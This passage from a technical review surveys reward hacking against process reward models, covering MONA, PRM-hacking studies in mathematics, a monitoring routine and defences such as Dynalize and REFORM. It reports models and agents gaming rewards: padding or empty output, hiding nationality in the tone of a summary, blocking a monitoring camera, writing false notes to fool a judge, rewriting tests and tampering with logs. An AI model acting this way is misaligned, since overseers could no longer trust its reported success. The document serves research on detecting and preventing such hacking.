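| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | not tested |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM, the model produced long, repetitive solutions, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues did not see this when they trained with CRM.

Although CRM uses the shaping formula, the theorem doesn't apply to it. When CRM trains a model without checked answers, there is no outcome reward to preserve, and the final potential stays at log S(T) instead of returning to 0. The model therefore learns to raise CRM's estimate of its own success. CRM's good results suggest that this estimate was hard to exploit, but a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still exploit it.

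CRM's reinforcement learning experiments cover only mathematics, and its definition of an error fits agent tasks less well. A shopping agent that opens the wrong listing can still buy the right item, so h should be close to 0 for that click. An accurate CRM might therefore assign almost all the blame to the final purchase, which the outcome reward already covers. CRM would be more informative in Sokoban, where a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

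### How far ahead each step's credit should reach

The trainer must also decide whether a step gets credit for rewards that come later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives it that credit, which lets an agent learn to plan but can also teach it to cheat over several steps. For example, a shopping agent could falsely write in its notes that it has checked the size, so that a judge later approves the purchase. If the note gets credit for that approval, the agent learns to write false notes.

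Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action is chosen to maximise

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent gets no credit for the rewards of later steps, so its planning has to come from the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

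They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods used the same step rewards and differed only in how far ahead the credit reached:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests that poor code could pass. MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
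- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had little effect on the decisions.
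- **Moving boxes.** In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes for a double reward. MONA taught it to push in one.

These results are the best evidence that step-level approval can prevent reward hacking without anyone having to detect it. They also show that step rewards alone aren't enough, because ordinary training used the same rewards and still led to hacking.

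MONA's protection also requires the overseer to judge whether an action looks useful without seeing what it leads to. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The hacking returned because the agent learned to pass the nationality to the frozen model. Choudhury's AgentPRM and other methods that estimate a step's value from rollouts would have the same weakness. DM-PRM doesn't meet MONA's requirement either, because its judge sees the outcome and its agent also gets credit for the final result.

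MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that returns the expected test answers. The search bonus would also remain a problem. If the overseer gave 0.1 points to every search and nothing to opening a listing, a MONA agent would keep searching, because the reward for a later purchase could no longer outweigh those points. To prevent this, the overseer has to recognise when another search is useless.

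MONA's main drawback is that it limits capability, because the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They intended MONA for later systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate.

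A trainer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In the box-moving experiment, longer horizons made hacking more likely, but an agent trained with less accurate approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons produced good performance without hacking. For a real agent, a trainer could start with a short horizon and lengthen it only while the results of independent checks of the agent's work keep improving.

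In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens in the box-moving task when a learned model supplies the approval. In the original results, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of attempts, while an agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9%. With Heath's best learned overseer, there was also no observed hacking, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts.

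This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely do the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. The learned overseer also needed examples of hacking to train on, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognise the hack. A longer run could show whether the agent learns the task, returns to blocking the camera, or does neither.

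## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during training

A process reward can rise because the agent is getting better at its task or because it is learning which actions the PRM overrates. The reward curve can look the same in both cases, so a developer needs measurements that don't come from the PRM to tell them apart.

### An agent that got worse as its reward rose

The clearest example in an agent comes from Choudhury, who trained an ALFWorld agent against a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts. After step 400 of the agent's training, its success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. The two evaluation sets have 139 and 134 games, so the drop is 16 or 17 games, a little over twice the standard error. The true drop may be smaller, because the 82% is the highest point on a noisy curve and therefore partly luck.

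Choudhury says this kind of hacking can occur because the policy drifts too far from the rollouts the PRM was trained on, or because there were too few rollouts for the PRM to generalise well. The two causes make each other worse. Suppose only 12 of the rollouts include putting an object down and picking it up again, and 9 of those happened to succeed. The PRM will probably score the move too highly. As training makes the move more common, the agent also reaches situations missing from the PRM's training data, where the PRM's scores are even less reliable.

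Choudhury used a KL term to limit the first cause by keeping the policy close to its previous version. To study the second, Choudhury trained PRMs on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts, but reported the process reward alongside the success rate only for the smaller set. The experiment therefore shows that the KL term didn't prevent hacking of a weak PRM, but not how much the extra rollouts would have helped.

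Choudhury also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require measuring success, by training several reward models on different parts of the data. If one model had overrated a move by chance, the others might have scored it lower. But every model's score rose during training, so the ensemble gave no warning. Choudhury doesn't explain why, but the models probably learned the same misleading patterns because all the parts contained attempts by similar policies at similar tasks. The scores might still have moved further apart as they rose, but Choudhury doesn't report how far apart they were.

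### Controlled studies in mathematics

The most detailed studies of PRM hacking train models to write solutions to mathematics problems, not to act in an environment. In mathematics, researchers can easily check the answers and swap one PRM for another while keeping the rest of the training the same. Hacking may differ in speed and form in agents.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) first tested how PRM scores respond to edited solutions. The scores barely changed, as they should, when an edit affected only the wording, but they often stayed high when an edit made the reasoning wrong. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, using a PRM's scores as the only reward. With a PRM from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about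 one of the competition's 30 problems. With a PRM from Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics.

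| Solutions | Average PRM reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |
| After training | 0.641 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain in reward, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The remaining 57% can't reflect much real improvement either, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. AIME problems are far too hard for such a small model, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. A model that can already solve some of its training problems might take longer to start exploiting the PRM.

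A developer can run the same test on an agent by rewording its reasoning without changing its actions, then scoring the steps again. If rewording removes more of the reward at each new checkpoint, the agent is increasingly learning to phrase its reasoning in ways that the PRM scores highly.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared two PRMs with the same design and the same training solutions. One learned from human labels for the first mistake in each solution. The other, uPRM, had no labels and learned from a language model's probabilities instead. If p⁺ₜ is the probability that the language model marks step t as correct, the score for a first mistake at step j is

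S(j) = log(1 − p⁺ⱼ) + Σₜ₍ₜ<ⱼ₎ log p⁺ₜ

For example, if three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, the third step is the most likely first mistake, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50. The language model scores several solutions together, which makes its judgements more reliable. uPRM learns to choose the positions that score highest.

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained three models against each PRM, using the minimum-based credit from PURE.

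| Model in training | PRM with human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked at about iteration 30 | Hacked at about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 iterations | No hacking seen in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred iterations | No hacking seen in 532 iterations |

The hacking also took different forms. Against the PRM with human labels, the models produced empty or extremely short replies, which scored about 0.65. Against uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one sensible opening step and stopped. For instance, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote down the two cases without solving them and scored 0.99.

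Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a third PRM in the ordinary supervised way, but on labels produced by uPRM. The policy still hacked it, but by putting a full solution into one long step instead of giving empty replies, which suggests that the labels determined the form of the hacking. The researchers also note that uPRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating mistakes, so a PRM's benchmark accuracy doesn't show how long it can be used in training before the policy hacks it.

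These results also weaken an earlier recommendation to check the final answers to a tenth of the problems, which had kept training stable in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Gadetsky and colleagues checked the same share, but all three models still hacked the PRM trained on human labels. In one run with the smallest model, hacking started earlier with the checks than without them. Checking more answers, or giving the checked answers more weight, might work better.

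In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked for the incentive to hack in about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions from a range of subjects, without training a policy. Each line of reasoning had a label of +1 or −1. Adding these labels to a reward of 1 for the right answer gives long attempts an advantage. For example, an attempt with ten plausible lines and a wrong answer scores 10, while one with three good lines and the right answer scores only 4. In the study, about 30% of the attempts with the highest total for their question had the wrong answer. With Delta, the correction that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the share was still about 21%.

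Forbes and colleagues propose two corrections that reduce this share to zero. The simpler one subtracts the attempt's average step reward from each step:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − mean(F)

The first correction makes the step rewards sum to zero, so an attempt's total reward depends only on its answer. The second lowers the step rewards of failed attempts, or raises those of correct ones, just enough to keep the correct ones ahead. Correct attempts therefore always score higher than failed ones, but this follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show how well a model would learn. With the first correction, as with potential-based shaping, the step rewards would have no effect in ordinary GRPO. An algorithm that credits each step with the rewards after it would still use them, but those partial sums don't cancel out, so a developer would have to test for reward hacking again.

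### Four kinds of hack

How a trainer combines step scores helps predict which hack will appear. Adding the scores encourages padding. In one form of padding, which Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving", the model writes preliminary remarks that the PRM scores highly but never attempts the solution, where it might make a mistake. Taking the lowest score encourages short output, because each extra step could lower the score.

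Subtracting a baseline from every step's reward can favor solutions with fewer steps. Suppose two solutions both have a total process reward of 0.6, and the trainer subtracts 0.1 per step. If one has three steps and the other has ten, their totals become 0.3 and −0.4. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a baseline of this kind taught the model to write everything as a single step.

Repetitive solutions can get past the answer check as well as the PRM. In a run with doubled process rewards, Cheng and colleagues found that long, highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check at training step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. Giving these solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

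| Hack | Form in mathematics | Agent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Needless steps, or preliminary remarks without a solution | Under a hand-written rule, an ALFWorld agent kept looking around and examining objects |
| Empty output | Blank replies, a stock sentence, or only the first step | None reported in the agent studies above |
| One giant step | A whole solution written as one step | None reported; an agent that runs code could put many actions into one script |
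| Repetition | Repeated text that still passes the answer check | *Lean4AgenticRL* describes how an agent can mislead a judge by rerunning the same test |

Agents can also hack the reward by attacking their environment, which a model that only writes a solution can't do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes attacks such as rewriting the tests or tampering with the logs. These raise the measured success rate as well as the reward, so the agent must not be able to change the check that the developer uses for monitoring.

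### A monitoring routine

The following routine needs a reliable outcome check and a set of tasks that the agent never trains on.

1. Measure success on the held-out tasks at regular intervals, for example every 50 or 100 updates. Use the same tasks and settings each time, without help from the PRM in choosing actions.
2. Plot the process reward against the success rate. Also compare the average process reward of successful and failed attempts. If failures are catching up, the PRM is becoming less useful even if success hasn't fallen yet.
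3. Record the number of steps, the length of the text, the KL divergence from the starting policy and the share of each kind of action after every update. These cost almost nothing to measure.
4. At each success check, read about 20 failed attempts with the highest process rewards. Read a few high-scoring successes too, in case the outcome check has passed something it shouldn't have.
5. Stop when success falls clearly below its best level, and return to the best saved checkpoint.

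The third item has to run at every update because hacking can start suddenly. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, but the repetition collapse took fewer than five steps. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, the PRM reward and the KL divergence jumped when hacking began, and response length dropped sharply. Slower changes are harder to see in these measures. For example, the policy that exploited the Skywork PRM's preference for a certain style kept writing elaborate solutions, so monitoring for a drop in length would not have revealed the hacking.

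For the stopping rule, "clearly below" can mean two standard errors of the difference between two checks, calculated as for two batches of identical replays. At a 70% success rate, this is about 6.5 percentage points with 400 held-out tasks and about 11 points with 134, so a developer who relies on a small test set may notice hacking late. Comparing results task by task reduces the noise, because the same tasks tend to be hard at both checks.

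The next table shows how the routine might work for a shopping agent. The numbers are invented, with 400 held-out tasks.

| Update | Success | Process reward per step | Steps per attempt | Attempts ending in a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 0.42 | 9 | 94% |
| 200 | 70% | 0.51 | 10 | 93% |
| 300 | 71% | 0.60 | 14 | 86% |
| 400 | 66% | 0.68 | 19 | 77% |
| 500 | 60% | 0.74 | 24 | 68% |

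At update 300, success is still at its highest, but attempts have become longer and fewer of them end in a purchase. The developer should read the highest-scoring failures at this point, and would probably find the agent searching repeatedly without buying. At update 400, success is five points below its best, which could be chance. At update 500, it is 11 points below, so the developer stops the run, as the rule requires, then returns to update 200 or 300 and fixes the reward before continuing.

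This rule sometimes gives a false alarm, especially after many checks, because it compares each result with the best one so far, which luck tends to inflate. Repeating the evaluation on other held-out tasks before discarding any training catches most false alarms. The final agent also needs testing on tasks not used to choose the checkpoint.

### Limiting drift and retraining the PRM

A KL penalty towards the previous policy limits how far the agent can move before its PRM is out of date. Choudhury doesn't report a run without the penalty, so those experiments don't directly test its effect. The penalty slows all change, including improvement. For example, adding one to iStar lowered its success rate on WebShop. Hacking occurred despite a KL penalty in both Choudhury's run and Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, so it is better to treat the penalty as a way to delay hacking.

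Retraining the PRM on fresh rollouts corrects the scores the agent has begun to exploit. Suppose the PRM gives a move a 0.8 chance of success, but the agent succeeds in only 10 of 50 new attempts that include the move. The new training target is then 0.2. In every round of Choudhury's main experiment, the success rate levelled off as the agent exploited the current PRM. It rose again after retraining, though only slightly in the third round. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because no run continued with the old PRM for the same amount of training. However, the success rate fell in the 10,000-rollout run, which suggests that the old PRM would have done worse.

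Each round of retraining the PRM requires thousands of new attempts and depends on the outcome check. If the agent has found a way to fool that check, the new attempts will train the PRM to reward the trick.

### Penalties discovered during training

For tasks without an outcome check, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to catch hacks as they appear. Their method, Dynalize, has a large language model read 32 of the policy's responses every five training steps, together with their rewards. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

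r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A penalty leaves the list when no response triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on counselling conversations and story writing, using reward models that score whole responses. They measured quality with separate benchmarks.

| Task | Reward model alone: best, final | With Dynalize: best, final |
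|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69, 3.37 | 3.92, 3.80 |
| Story writing | 58.9, 54.8 | 62.1, 60.5 |

With Dynalize, quality still fell from its peak, but by less, and the final models were better than the best ones trained on the reward model alone. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Neither habit is harmful in a single response, so a judge that reads one response at a time could easily miss them. This is a good reason to compare many attempts when looking for hacks in an agent.

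Baldo and colleagues also trained the counsellor on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. This is their closest test to an agent's task, though it involves no tools. The reward model's input now included habits the counsellor repeated within a conversation, but quality again fell as the reward rose, except with Dynalize, which kept quality high.

They then tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 new preference pairs to the original 30,000 or so and training again. In each new pair, the losing response showed one of the discovered habits. The policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs was almost the same as before (78.6% against 78.5%), so measuring accuracy did not reveal either set of faults. A single repair is therefore much weaker than Choudhury's repeated retraining,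 which tests the PRM against the current policy in every round.

Dynalize can find a hack only after it has appeared in several responses, and checking every response adds computation. For an agent, the penalties should target actions and results, not its written reasoning. Penalizing the reasoning may teach the agent to stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it, and the developer would lose a useful way of spotting hacks.

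### Finding a reward model's errors in advance

A developer can also search for errors in the reward model before the policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide this search. REFORM generates good responses that the reward model scores too low and bad responses that it scores too high. It then adds them to the training data with the correct preference and retrains the reward model. The search starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, because those pairs strongly influence what it learns.

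On two datasets about helpful and harmless responses, the retrained models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones when the researchers added padding, repetition, capital letters or misspellings. Accuracy on unchanged pairs stayed about the same. Pathmanathan and Huang don't present REFORM as a complete solution, and they tested it on whole responses, not individual steps. The method also assumes that a generated "good" response is good. A developer training an agent could check this by running the actions and looking at the outcome.

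Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, search for many different errors in a PRM's scoring at once. They edit correct solutions to school mathematics problems so that the answer is wrong, and record each case where the PRM's score rises. They try five kinds of edit at five sizes and keep the worst case for each of the 25 combinations. An ordinary search for the largest error would tend to return many versions of the same one.

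With a PRM from Qwen, padding caused 44 such errors when the score was the average over steps, with a largest gain of 0.294. When the score was the lowest step, it caused only one. The reason is simple arithmetic. Adding m steps with an average score of ū to a solution of k steps with an average of r̄ changes the overall average by

m / (k + m) × (ū − r̄)

When the score is the mean of the step rewards, adding high-scoring steps raises it. If five steps average 0.7 and an edit adds five more that average 0.95, the score rises by 0.125. Using the minimum step reward instead prevents this, because adding steps can never raise the minimum. But the minimum also favours very short output during training, so switching to it may replace one form of reward hacking with another.

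Training the PRM on the errors reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest gain from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The PRM was still as good as before at choosing the best of four solutions. Shihab and Afrin attribute the improvement to training on errors in general, not to the diversity of the collection, so the diverse search is mainly useful for showing which kinds of weakness exist.

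A high coverage figure from such a search can be misleading. Shihab and Afrin built an artificial example with 576 regions in which they knew the worst error everywhere. After they repaired 96% of the regions, the worst remaining error was still 62% of the original maximum. With one region left to repair, it was 15%. High coverage does limit the average error. If errors are at most 0.02 in the repaired regions and at most 1 elsewhere, 96% coverage keeps the average below 0.06. But reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward rather than sampling errors at random, so one large remaining error can be enough for reward hacking.

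A guarantee about the worst case needs more information:

worst error ≤ ε + L × d

The error on any possible attack is at most ε + Ld, where ε is the largest error among the tested cases, d is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested case, and L is the most that the error can change per unit of distance. With ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and d = 0.1, no error could exceed 0.07. The 25 combinations of edit and size don't provide these values, because two edits in the same combination can have very different meanings, and an attack may be of a kind that nobody tested.
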